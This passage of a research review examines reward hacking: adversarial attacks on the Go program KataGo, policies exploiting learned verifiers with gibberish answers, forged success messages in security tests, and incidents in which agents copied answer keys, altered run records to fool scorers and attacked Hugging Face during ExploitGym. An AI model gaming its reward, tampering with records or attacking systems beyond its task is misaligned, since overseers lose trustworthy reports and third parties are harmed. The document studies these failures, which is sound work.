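| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
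| A different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All the adversaries in the table used versions of the cyclic attack. The compute figures include the earlier adversaries from which each one started.

Training on attack positions worked well against known attacks. One new adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, using an unrelated trick in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. After KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training data, the adversary won none of 200 games. The win rate of the cyclic adversary in the first row fell from 65% to 3% in the same way. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which formed a larger ring and won 75% of games.

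The second defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, as long as it used some search. It was also harder to attack from scratch. A new adversary with 5% of KataGo's training compute won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the defence made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The original version beat the hardened one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

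KataGo's developer suspected that the program misjudged large rings because its convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but was still vulnerable, which shows that convolution was not the whole cause. Its adversary had used far more compute than the program, so the result is weak evidence of how much compute an attack needs.

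As with retrained reward models and patched program checks, each defence stopped the known attack but not one found by a new search. A person who understood one cyclic attack could easily have avoided all the others, yet training KataGo on one version gave it little protection from the next. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, so searches that use less compute might make this kind of training more effective. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which looks for situations that an agent handles badly, without having to train an adversary.

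### More varied opponents, and other kinds of game

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the underlying problem is self-play, which gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. They suggest training against a population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports some support for this from a fighting game. Its experiments also involved freezing each player and training an exploiter against it. Players trained with league play or PSRO, two methods that maintain a population of strategies, were harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player setting. But people could still beat the players quite consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

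The adversary needs careful design when one player's loss is not the other's gain. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an ordinary adversary reduced every victim's reward to zero in a coin-collecting game by refusing to collect any coins, which reveals no flaw in the victims. When the researchers required the adversary's behaviour to be rational for some possible partner, the adversary found real weaknesses. One victim relied on the two agents always moving around each other clockwise, and its reward fell from 240 with its usual partner to 4.6 with the adversary.

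*When Actions Disappear* (2026) lets the adversary remove some of the victim's available moves. In versions of a small poker game, the adversary's choices did 2.2 times as much damage as random removals when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. Removing moves is a much stronger power than playing as an opponent, so these results are weaker evidence of what ordinary play could expose.

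### A correct reward and an exploitable player

KataGo's reward was correct throughout these attacks. Each loss to the adversary was a real loss under the rules, and nobody had altered the score or persuaded a judge. The error was in what KataGo had learned from its earlier wins and losses, above all in its estimates of who was winning. The attacks show that training on a reward that is hard to fake can still produce an exploitable system. They don't show that an optimiser can easily get credit for a win it hasn't earned.

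The adversary's results can also be read as an example of Goodhart's law. Winning 97% of games against KataGo would normally be excellent evidence of skill at Go, yet the adversary loses to beginners. If a developer had wanted a strong player and used wins against a frozen KataGo as the reward, the adversary would have been an exploit. Every win would be real, but beating one opponent is only a proxy for playing well. A reward based on real outcomes can therefore still fail if those outcomes aren't the ones the designer cares about.

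In one training run, the reward itself seemed open to exploitation. To save computing time, Tseng and colleagues stopped training games of Go after 900 moves and scored the board as it stood, which made the result an imperfect measure of who would have won. Their adversary learned to prolong games until they reached the limit, and the researchers worried that it might be collecting wins in positions that it would have lost if play had continued. When they began to count games that reached the limit as losses, the share of such games fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero when they made the penalty worse than any normal defeat.

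### Reward models trained on outcomes

Developers can train a reward model on outcomes instead of opinions. They check whether each of many solutions has the right final answer, train a model to predict this from the solution's text, and use its predictions as the reward where no answer key exists. Even if every training label is correct, the reward is still a learned estimate, like KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning. Correct labels remove the errors that a judge's mistakes would add to the training data, but the model may still be wrong about outputs unlike those it trained on, and training a policy to score highly can push it towards such outputs.

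Neither Go study tested a reward model, so applying their results to one is an argument by analogy. In one respect, a reward model is in a worse position than KataGo. When KataGo wrongly evaluated a position as winning, it went on to lose the game, and that loss could correct its later training. If a reward model scores a wrong solution too highly, the policy receives the reward and nothing corrects the mistake unless someone checks the answer. A policy can also write almost any text, while a Go adversary can only make legal moves and depends on KataGo's own moves to help build the losing position.

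The verifiers in Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier game are a closer test because they learned from known answers. One of them withstood every new attacker from the second round onwards, a better result than any of the Go defences achieved. But the verifier faced much simpler material, and the attackers' budgets are hard to compare, since the original cyclic adversary played about a million games.

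Most of the Go adversaries descended from a network with random weights, which had no tendency to play normal Go. When Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from KataGo's own weights instead, its win rate didn't improve in 50 million training steps, by which point other adversaries had made clear progress. A language model in training also starts from competent behaviour, so it may miss exploits that are far from what it usually writes. Lyu and colleagues' control runs fit this, since their policy never found a severe flaw in its judge that it had almost no tendency to exploit.

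## The same optimiser run against both kinds of reward

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) fairly compares rule-based answer checks with model-based verifiers by training the same policy on the same problems and changing only how the reward is computed.

### Rule checks and verifiers on the same problems

Huang and colleagues first measured how well three widely used rule-based checkers grade ordinary answers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label the answers as right or wrong. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right. But the checkers also rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, often because of notation. One rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4. The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, and on general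 science questions they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

To recover the missed answers, the researchers added a verifier that checked only the answers the rule had rejected. The policy earned the reward if either the rule or the verifier accepted its answer. This hybrid can only add to the rule's acceptances, so it removes none of the verifier's false positives. The comparison also isolates the verifier's effect fairly well, because any exploit that appears with the hybrid but not with the rule alone must come from the verifier.

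The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO. The table gives the score of the best checkpoint (saved version of the policy) from each run. The first two columns are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the third is the score on a benchmark of difficult science questions.

| Reward | Mathematics, DeepScaleR problems | Mathematics, Skywork-OR1 problems | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
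| Rule check alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule check and a general 1.5B model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rule check and General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rule check and R1-Distill-Verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

R1-Distill-Verifier is the general 1.5-billion-parameter model in the third row, fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers the rule had rejected, fine-tuning raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%.

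For about 450 training iterations on the DeepScaleR problems, R1-Distill-Verifier's rewards matched GPT-4o's labels. Then the training reward jumped, GPT-4o's score fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The policy had started answering with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. In one case the verifier treated a lone bracket as a set containing the reference answer, on the grounds that a set with one number in it is equivalent to that number. The training reward and GPT-4o's score diverged after about 400 iterations on the Skywork-OR1 problems and about 200 on the science questions. This did not happen with the rule check alone or with the general model that R1-Distill-Verifier came from.

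Comparing best checkpoints hides much of this damage. On the DeepScaleR problems, the run trained with the exploited verifier still scores slightly higher than the run trained with the rule check (55.6 against 55.0), because its best checkpoint came before the collapse.

General-Verifier did well in these runs, although all five of Li and colleagues' policies exploited it. Huang and colleagues used a larger policy, and their rule check rewarded most correct answers before they reached the verifier. Either difference may explain the better result, so that result doesn't show that the verifier is safe.

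### A verdict without written reasoning

The researchers then used xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. They call this type discriminative, and the type that reasons first generative. At every reported checkpoint, up to step 550, the training reward with xVerify stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score, and the gap did not grow. Accuracy on AIME 2024 competition problems reached 21.7%, compared with 15.3% for the best checkpoint trained on the rule check alone. The policy therefore gained from the answers that the rule check had missed, with no sign of exploitation.

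Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons. A verifier that reasons in writing can be misled by its own text, as happened with the lone bracket, and training on a plain right-or-wrong label may teach a model to ignore style. They didn't test either explanation separately, and xVerify also differs from R1-Distill-Verifier in size and training data.

The result appears to conflict with that of Liu and colleagues, whose policies visibly exploited judges that scored immediately but achieved high gold scores with judges that reasoned first. However, their judges had no reference answer and had to assess the response itself, and at least one of the high gold scores came from outputs that also fooled the gold judge. When a judge only has to decide whether two answers match, written reasoning may add more opportunities for error than it removes.

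The gold score in Huang and colleagues' runs is GPT-4o's judgment, and GPT-4o also selected the data for fine-tuning R1-Distill-Verifier. On 1,000 ordinary answers it agreed closely with two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.93), but that is weak evidence of its accuracy on unusual ones, since it accepted some of Zhao and colleagues' empty responses. The exploitation of R1-Distill-Verifier is still well established, because GPT-4o's score and benchmark accuracy both fell. The claims that other runs were free of exploitation are less secure, because outputs that both the verifier and GPT-4o wrongly accepted would not have created a gap between their scores. For xVerify, the steady rise in AIME accuracy makes that unlikely.

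### Thirteen attack patterns that the rules never faced

Huang and colleagues also attacked the verifiers directly with the 13 kinds of worthless answer that Lyu and colleagues later reused. They submitted one answer of each kind to 471 problems. The attack success rate is the share of problems on which the verifier accepted the answer.

| Verifier | Average over 13 patterns | Most successful pattern |
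|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.7% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| General 1.5B model | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier, fine-tuned from it | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| General-Verifier | 7.7% | 28.5% |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| xVerify, 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning seems to have made the 1.5-billion-parameter model easier to fool, but some of the increase from 12.3% to 18.8% may come from a change in the prompt. The general models received only the reference answer and the policy's answer, with an instruction to reject nonsense such as a random string. The fine-tuned verifiers also received the question, but their prompt had no such instruction.

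The prompt may also explain why Zhao and colleagues got a very different result. They found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of empty responses, while Huang and colleagues found that it accepted lone symbols on 0.4% of problems. Zhao and colleagues' prompt included the question by default, and when they removed the question, the model stopped accepting empty responses on school arithmetic.

Newer judges also resist these strings better. When Lyu and colleagues submitted their 14 strings to Qwen3.8-27B, it accepted one on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4% and the rest on none. Because it accepted so few, they didn't train a policy against it. The older success rates are therefore a poor guide to current judges, though a fixed list can't show how a judge would do against a new search.

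Huang and colleagues tested the 13 patterns only on models, not on rule-based checks, so the evidence that rules resist exploitation comes from the training runs. Like Zhao and colleagues' inputs, the patterns would be an unfair test of a program, because programs make different mistakes. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, looked for such mistakes in small programs that checked mathematics answers, tool calls and code. The programs contained realistic bugs, such as accepting the first number in a response, and simple search reliably found the resulting false positives. Ray compared buggy checkers with strict ones, so the experiment shows that such bugs are easy to exploit once present, but not how common they are in the checkers developers use.

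### A task with a computable true reward

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels as the best available gold score, but some tasks don't need a judge to provide one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where software can compute the true reward exactly. A set of rules decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, such as sending an email, based on ten features of the request. These include the user's role and whether the message contains passwords. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all.

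The policy receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision. A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing them settles the decision whatever the other features are, and it is minimal if no feature can be left out. Let P be the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Let R be the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation cites. The true reward is

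2PR / (P + R),

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

In one logged example, the policy cited eight features when three were enough. All three were among the eight, so R was 1, but P was 3/8, and the true reward was about 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then replaced the true reward with several imperfect ones, but still computed the true reward for every output. The outcome-only reward checks that the explanation states the right decision. The sufficiency reward measures how far the cited features settle the decision. It doesn't penalise padding, because a long enough list always settles the decision, and it gave the explanation with eight features the maximum score. A third reward uses R alone, so it also ignores irrelevant features. Another uses a language model, Claude Haiku, as a judge.

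Before training, they measured each reward's selection error, which is the probability that the imperfect reward scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. To measure it, they wrote test explanations of known quality and compared them in pairs whose true rewards differed. A perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. The measure ignores errors that don't change the ranking.

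The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, trained for 150 steps on each reward. Its true score on rule sets not seen in training began at 0.731.

| Reward used in training | Selection error | True score afterwards | Steps with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 | 11 and 24 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | 0.714 | 137 |
| R alone | 0.193 | 0.692 | 75 |
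| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 0.667 and 0.639 | 68 and 51 |

Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two training runs. The mean for the true reward is 0.871, so the judge did about as well as the exact calculation.

The sufficiency reward had the worst result, and the policy exploited it in the way the researchers had predicted. In the run that ended at 0.667, this reward still gave the policy's explanations 0.940 on average. The policy learned to cite more features without writing longer explanations, so a length limit would not have caught it. A program calculates the sufficiency reward exactly, without using anyone's opinion, but the policy exploited it because it measures the wrong thing.

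### Why the judge did well

The judge only listed the features an explanation mentioned, a much narrower job than most judges have. Software then compared the list with the known minimal reasons and calculated the score with the usual formula. A persuasive explanation gained little, since the judge didn't rate the explanation's quality. The policy could still have raised its score with wording that made the judge misread which features an explanation cited, but there is no sign that it did.

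The search was also small. With eight outputs per step, the judge scored about 1,200 training outputs in a single run. Huang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems per batch. If each iteration used one batch, their policy produced about 3.7 million answers before the exploits took over. The judge might not have held up as well in a search that large.

Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the policy to exploit the judge, because it gave higher scores than the true reward at the start of training. The selection error correctly suggested otherwise. Over 13 runs with imperfect rewards, they found that the loss in true score compared with training on the true reward was roughly

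β · s · u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps that gave a signal. The constant β was 1.81 for rewards that were too generous on average and 0.77 for rewards that were too strict. For the first sufficiency run, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.21, which matches the measured loss of 0.204. For the outcome-only run it gives 0.07, less than half of the measured 0.158.

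The constants did not hold in a second implementation, though generous rewards still did more harm for a given selection error. Training on sufficiency gave a lower true score than training on the exact reward in all ten further runs, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference and ruled out three. Selection error therefore looks useful for ranking rewards before training, but it can't yet predict how much damage a reward will do.

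### Hard to fool, but blind to what matters

No policy in this experiment exploited the outcome-only reward. That reward depends only on whether an explanation states the right decision, and the prompt had already supplied the decision. Nearly every explanation therefore earned the full reward. GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group, so 137 of the 150 steps taught the policy nothing. Its final true score of 0.714 was within the margin of error of its starting score.

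This is a weak test of outcome rewards in general, because producing the outcome took no effort. On a hard mathematics problem, the designer mostly wants the right answer, but here the designer wanted a good explanation, and the outcome contained no information about that. A policy with such a reward can also get worse unnoticed. In one run on the second implementation, the outcome-only policy ended 0.094 below its control while its reward stayed near the maximum. That loss was as large as the one sufficiency caused.

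The same gap can appear on hard problems when the method matters as well as the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Helff and colleagues in which models were supposed to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the predicted labels were right. After training, some models listed the labels instead, one of them on up to 74% of hard tasks. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers a similar conjecture about difficult science questions. If only the final answer earns reward, guessing an answer and checking it is always better than giving up, and a correct guess earns the same reward as a correct derivation. The paper does not test this explanation.

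Even a true reward that is computed exactly depends on what its designer chose to compute. Arunkumar and colleagues also tested their policies on real access rules from public software. The policy that had learned to pad its explanations had the highest average true reward, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two policies trained on that reward. The differences are too small to be reliable, but they show how padding can go unpenalised even under this formula. On those rules, listing nearly every feature gained as much reward for completeness as it lost for irrelevance.

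### One attacker against a rule and eight judges

In these training runs, the policy exploited a reward only if it happened to come across an exploit. The best comparison would give one deliberate attacker the same task, budget and access against both kinds of reward. No published study appears to do this for rewards used in training. The closest is *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026), which uses verdicts from security tests instead.

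Security tools that try out attacks on a computer system often judge whether each attack worked by reading the system's response. Anyone who can write part of that response can try to fake a success. Fujiyama and Shamim took 147 cases where no attack had succeeded and let the attacker control a growing share of the response, in 13 steps. The tool's rule-based check failed when the attacker controlled 2% of the text. The eight language-model judges failed at a median of 50%.

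They also searched for the shortest text that would fake a success. Fooling the rule took between 3 and 22 characters across six versions. Fooling the four judges took a median of 20 to 79 characters, depending on the judge, and each judge was not fooled in three or four of 12 cases. The rule was therefore much easier to fool than the judges, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for outcomes.

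The rule failed because it looked for certain text in a response that the attacker could write. A program produced the verdict, but it checked only a claim about the outcome. When the researchers moved the decisive evidence to a place the attacker couldn't write to, attack success fell from 97% to zero. This fix fails if the system under test is itself the adversary, because it relies on that system being honest.

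The researchers found the same pattern in the tool's other rules. An attacker could fool nine of the tool's 15 rules, and all nine relied on evidence that the attacker could both write and predict. They then predicted which of 16 further rules an attacker could fool. They were right about 13 with the attacker they had first specified, and about all 16 after they gave the attacker slightly more freedom. They made that change because one prediction had failed, so 13 is the fairer figure.

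The study is limited as evidence about training because nobody optimised a model against the verdicts. The judges were also all open-weight models, and both authors are affiliated with a security company. But the study separates two properties that people often treat as one, since a check can be deterministic without being grounded in an outcome.

### Other comparisons

Several experiments described earlier also trained the same policy on both kinds of reward. Those by Wang, by Kenton and colleagues, and by Wen and colleagues all favour the outcome reward, but in each case that reward also had information the other lacked.

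The studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggest how the kinds of failure differ, although the studies use different tasks and models. In an experiment by Zhang, incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.20. When Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model as the reward, accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 71% to 31%. When Wu and colleagues let a policy overwrite the program that evaluated it, the policy cheated 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of the problems. In these studies, weak tests only hid a lack of progress, while a check that the policy could rewrite did more harm than the learned reward.

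*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward without an optimiser. An agent handled customer-service requests, and a program checked whether the database ended in the right state. A judge that read only the record of the conversation passed 17.3% of the runs that had failed. A rubric derived from past outcomes reduced this to 11.5%, but the difference was only three runs. Agents that are only trying to do the task can therefore produce failures that look like successes in the record, and training on such a judge could reward those errors from the start.

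Forecasting would be a particularly good way to compare the two kinds of reward. Researchers could reward one policy for the accuracy of its probabilities after the events have happened, and another according to a judge's opinion of the same kind of forecast before they happen. Later events would then provide a gold score that neither policy could have seen in advance. It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment.

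### Reference answers

An outcome check usually uses the right answer, which a judge often lacks, so comparing the two mixes the benefit of having the answer with the benefit of avoiding a judge's opinion. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, known answers beat a judge alone by nearly five points, and either benefit could explain the gap.

Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every verifier the reference answer. Some of the verifiers were still easy to exploit, but xVerify, which did little more than compare two answers, was hard to exploit. Arunkumar and colleagues' judge also had a narrow, factual question to answer, and a program applied the standard. These results suggest that much of a judge's weakness comes from how much it has to decide. They apply only where someone already knows the answer, so they don't show that a judge can safely assess an essay.

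Judges without a reference answer may also catch a smaller share of wrong answers as policies improve. Gupta and Joshi report that one such verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A rule that compares an answer with a key doesn't depend on the model's skill in this way, although a more capable model may be better at finding bugs in the rule.

### Room to act

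Most attacks on judges come from models that can only write text, while many attacks on program checks come from agents that can edit files and replace tools. The many exploits of command-line tasks therefore don't show that tests are weaker than judges, because agents with that access could tamper with judges too.

Wahi also argues that comparisons of optimisation methods must keep the environment and available actions the same, and that researchers should report any change as part of the experiment. Huang and colleagues' comparison meets this standard because the policy could only write answers and had no access to the scoring software. Arunkumar and colleagues' comparison does too. Both therefore provide evidence about policies that write text, but not about agents that can act on the scorer.

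### Missed correct answers

A low false-positive rate means little unless the checker also accepts correct work. The rule checks in Huang and colleagues' study accepted almost no wrong answers, but they rejected about one correct answer in seven. This probably explains why the policies trained on rules alone scored lower than those trained with a sound verifier. Exploits and rejected correct answers both lower final accuracy, so final accuracy alone can't show which reward was harder to fool.

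Gupta and Joshi give a formula for the overall strength of a training signal when errors are random. If ρ₊ is the false-positive rate and ρ₋ is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, the signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

Cai and colleagues measured two checkers on MATH-500, and J is about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the language model. If the checkers' errors were random, training with the language model would be a little over half as fast as training with the rule. Random errors would not explain a collapse like that of R1-Distill-Verifier, which happens because a policy learns to trigger the checker's errors.

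The formula also treats a false acceptance and a false rejection as equally bad, but experimental results differ on which does more harm. With the same J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues got a final score of 16.0 on programming tasks when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. Mitsuhashi and colleagues, whose work Arunkumar and colleagues discuss, found that false rejections did more harm on school arithmetic.

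Rejecting correct answers can also strengthen the incentive to exploit a checker. The rule that recognised only 47% of correct answers on the science questions would more than double the ratio of rewarded exploits to rewarded honest answers, compared with a checker that recognised them all. GRPO would also reinforce each exploit more strongly because fewer answers in each group would be rewarded. A strict checker may therefore have fewer exploits than a lenient one but train the policy more strongly to use them. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to compare rules and judges that reject the same share of correct answers.

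## Exploits observed outside controlled experiments

In most of the experiments so far, researchers set out to study exploits, but developers also find them by accident. These cases show that systems can attack the evaluator without being told to, but such cases rarely include a control or a count of honest runs.

### Copied answers and copied vocabulary

The production system that copied its judge's vocabulary also produced a much cruder exploit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running such systems, mostly to review contracts and compliance documents. In these systems, one language model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrites another model's instructions to find versions that score better.

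In early runs, the agents being tested could open files, and they copied the expected answers from earlier evaluation results left in their workspace. These runs scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, while the same system scored 68.1% without tools or leftover files. Across six sets of cases, every run with the exploit scored 100%, and runs without it scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

A mistake in the tests revealed the exploit. One of the 47 cases required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation, which no sensible reading of the contract would suggest. A perfect score therefore meant that the agent had seen the answers. Wahi now recommends including an impossible case in every set, but concedes that an agent could avoid detection by failing that case on purpose.

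The reward was mixed, because a language-model judge decided whether the agent's findings satisfied a written answer. The text the agent copied matched that answer, so the agent didn't have to fool the judge, and an exact-match program would have accepted the text too. The remedy was to keep the answers away from the agent.

The vocabulary exploit did depend on a judgment, in which the judge compared the agent's explanation with a human reviewer's. The optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favoured. Wahi attributes the whole rise in the score to this wording, because the agent became no more precise at finding defects. But that precision doesn't measure whether the explanations were sound, and the judge had previously failed a correct explanation for lacking a stock phrase, so some of the rise may have come from good explanations that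 it used to reject.

Optimisers also exploited scores that involved no persuasion. One prototype scored a judge by the average gap between its ratings of code and a set of reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, so the judge stopped producing ratings and the scoring software filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. This happened to reduce the average gap from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the placeholder rubric as the best version. In another case, a data bug had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked compulsory tax clauses. The agent lost marks for correctly reporting the missing clauses, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

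Wahi warns that these examples do not show how common each failure is. The test sets were small, the figures come from single runs, and all the models belonged to one family. Over roughly 50 rounds of optimisation, the automatic safeguards intervened 13 times. Six interventions reversed a change that had lowered the score, and only one caught an agent copying answers.

### Exploits in training and on public tests

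Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, sets agents tasks in simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. Developers can also use its verifier as a reward in training. The verifier compares every action that changes something with a set of actions prepared by people (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026). A program does most of the checking, covering exact values, the order of dependent actions and their timing. A language-model judge assesses free text that a program can't compare, such as the wording of a message.

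An agent in training got past this verifier by overwhelming the judge. The fix kept the judge and added anti-hacking checks to the comparison of actions. On 450 human-labelled runs, 99% of those the verifier accepted were real successes, compared with 53% for a language model judging alone. This supports giving a judge as little as possible to decide. But the figures measure accuracy on a fixed set of runs, so they don't show how well the repaired verifier would resist another agent in training.

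Early in 2026, a purely judgment-based reward led several versions of ChatGPT to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports OpenAI's explanation that it had trained a model with a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and that this reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. The trained model learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used its outputs to fine-tune later models, which learned to do the same.

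Several of Rogero's other cases involve agents that looked up answers. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic found two runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and recovered the answer key, and sixteen in which it tried and failed. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, where agents repair real software and tests check the result. The model classified 63% of the successful repairs as the result of finding a known solution. Those repairs may still fix the software, but they count as exploits because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the agent can work out a repair.

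### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can use a given security flaw to break into a program. The agent proves success by submitting a secret string called a flag. Out of tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 began exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though their task required neither the messages nor the attack.

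METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to produce correct flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how a flag had been obtained. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they wrongly believed that a language model would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They searched Hugging Face for clues about this judge.

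The actual reward was therefore an outcome check, and the agents already had what they needed to beat it. They put much more effort into getting past a judge that didn't exist. This can't show whether a real judge would have caught them, but it suggests that agents would also try to exploit a judge added to inspect their methods.

OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents were instead trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR considers this motive less important, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. With hundreds of agents involved, both motives probably played a part. METR based its conclusion on about 1,300 run records and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was far too much for its investigators to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

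METR and OpenAI agree that the deception was aimed at automated scoring. METR found that at least 20% of the agents whose runs it examined were clearly interested in altering the records of those runs, and in the cases it saw, the purpose was always to fool the scorer. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The two organisations seem to differ on whether any alterations succeeded. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the records, while OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors.

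Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI also blames training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library by observing what the library did. The agent instead gained access to the library and copied it, and the reward reinforced the copying. OpenAI says that such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. That would fit how reinforcement learning works, but the explanation rests on OpenAI's account alone because METR's investigation didn't cover training.

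### METR's counts of cheating

METR also records cheating when it tests AI models, mainly on software tasks. It counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model tested with the same standard agent software, but gave no percentage. Two of the model's exploits targeted program checks. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

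METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated, which made the result almost meaningless.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
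|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents in that assessment cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. Rogero, citing the same assessment, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark where an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Neither figure is a general rate of cheating, because the first is a share of apparent successes across many tasks, while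 the second covers one benchmark and includes failed attempts to cheat.

Rates also change with the instructions and the setting. In a 2025 experiment that Rogero reproduces, METR found cheating in 80% of runs with the original prompt, still 80% when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, and 95% when it asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses.

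The number of exploits found depends on how people look for them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two methods used on OpenAI's model o3. Where scores had no upper limit, METR first inspected runs with unusually high scores. It found cheating in three groups of tasks, then read every run in those groups and found many more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. Where the maximum score was 1, a high score wasn't suspicious, so METR had another model read the outputs. Both methods flagged many runs that turned out not to be cheating.

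If later models appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, since that suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. Rogero's survey finds no consistent relationship between cheating and capability. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for the GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern except for Claude models, and another, SpecBench, showed the opposite.

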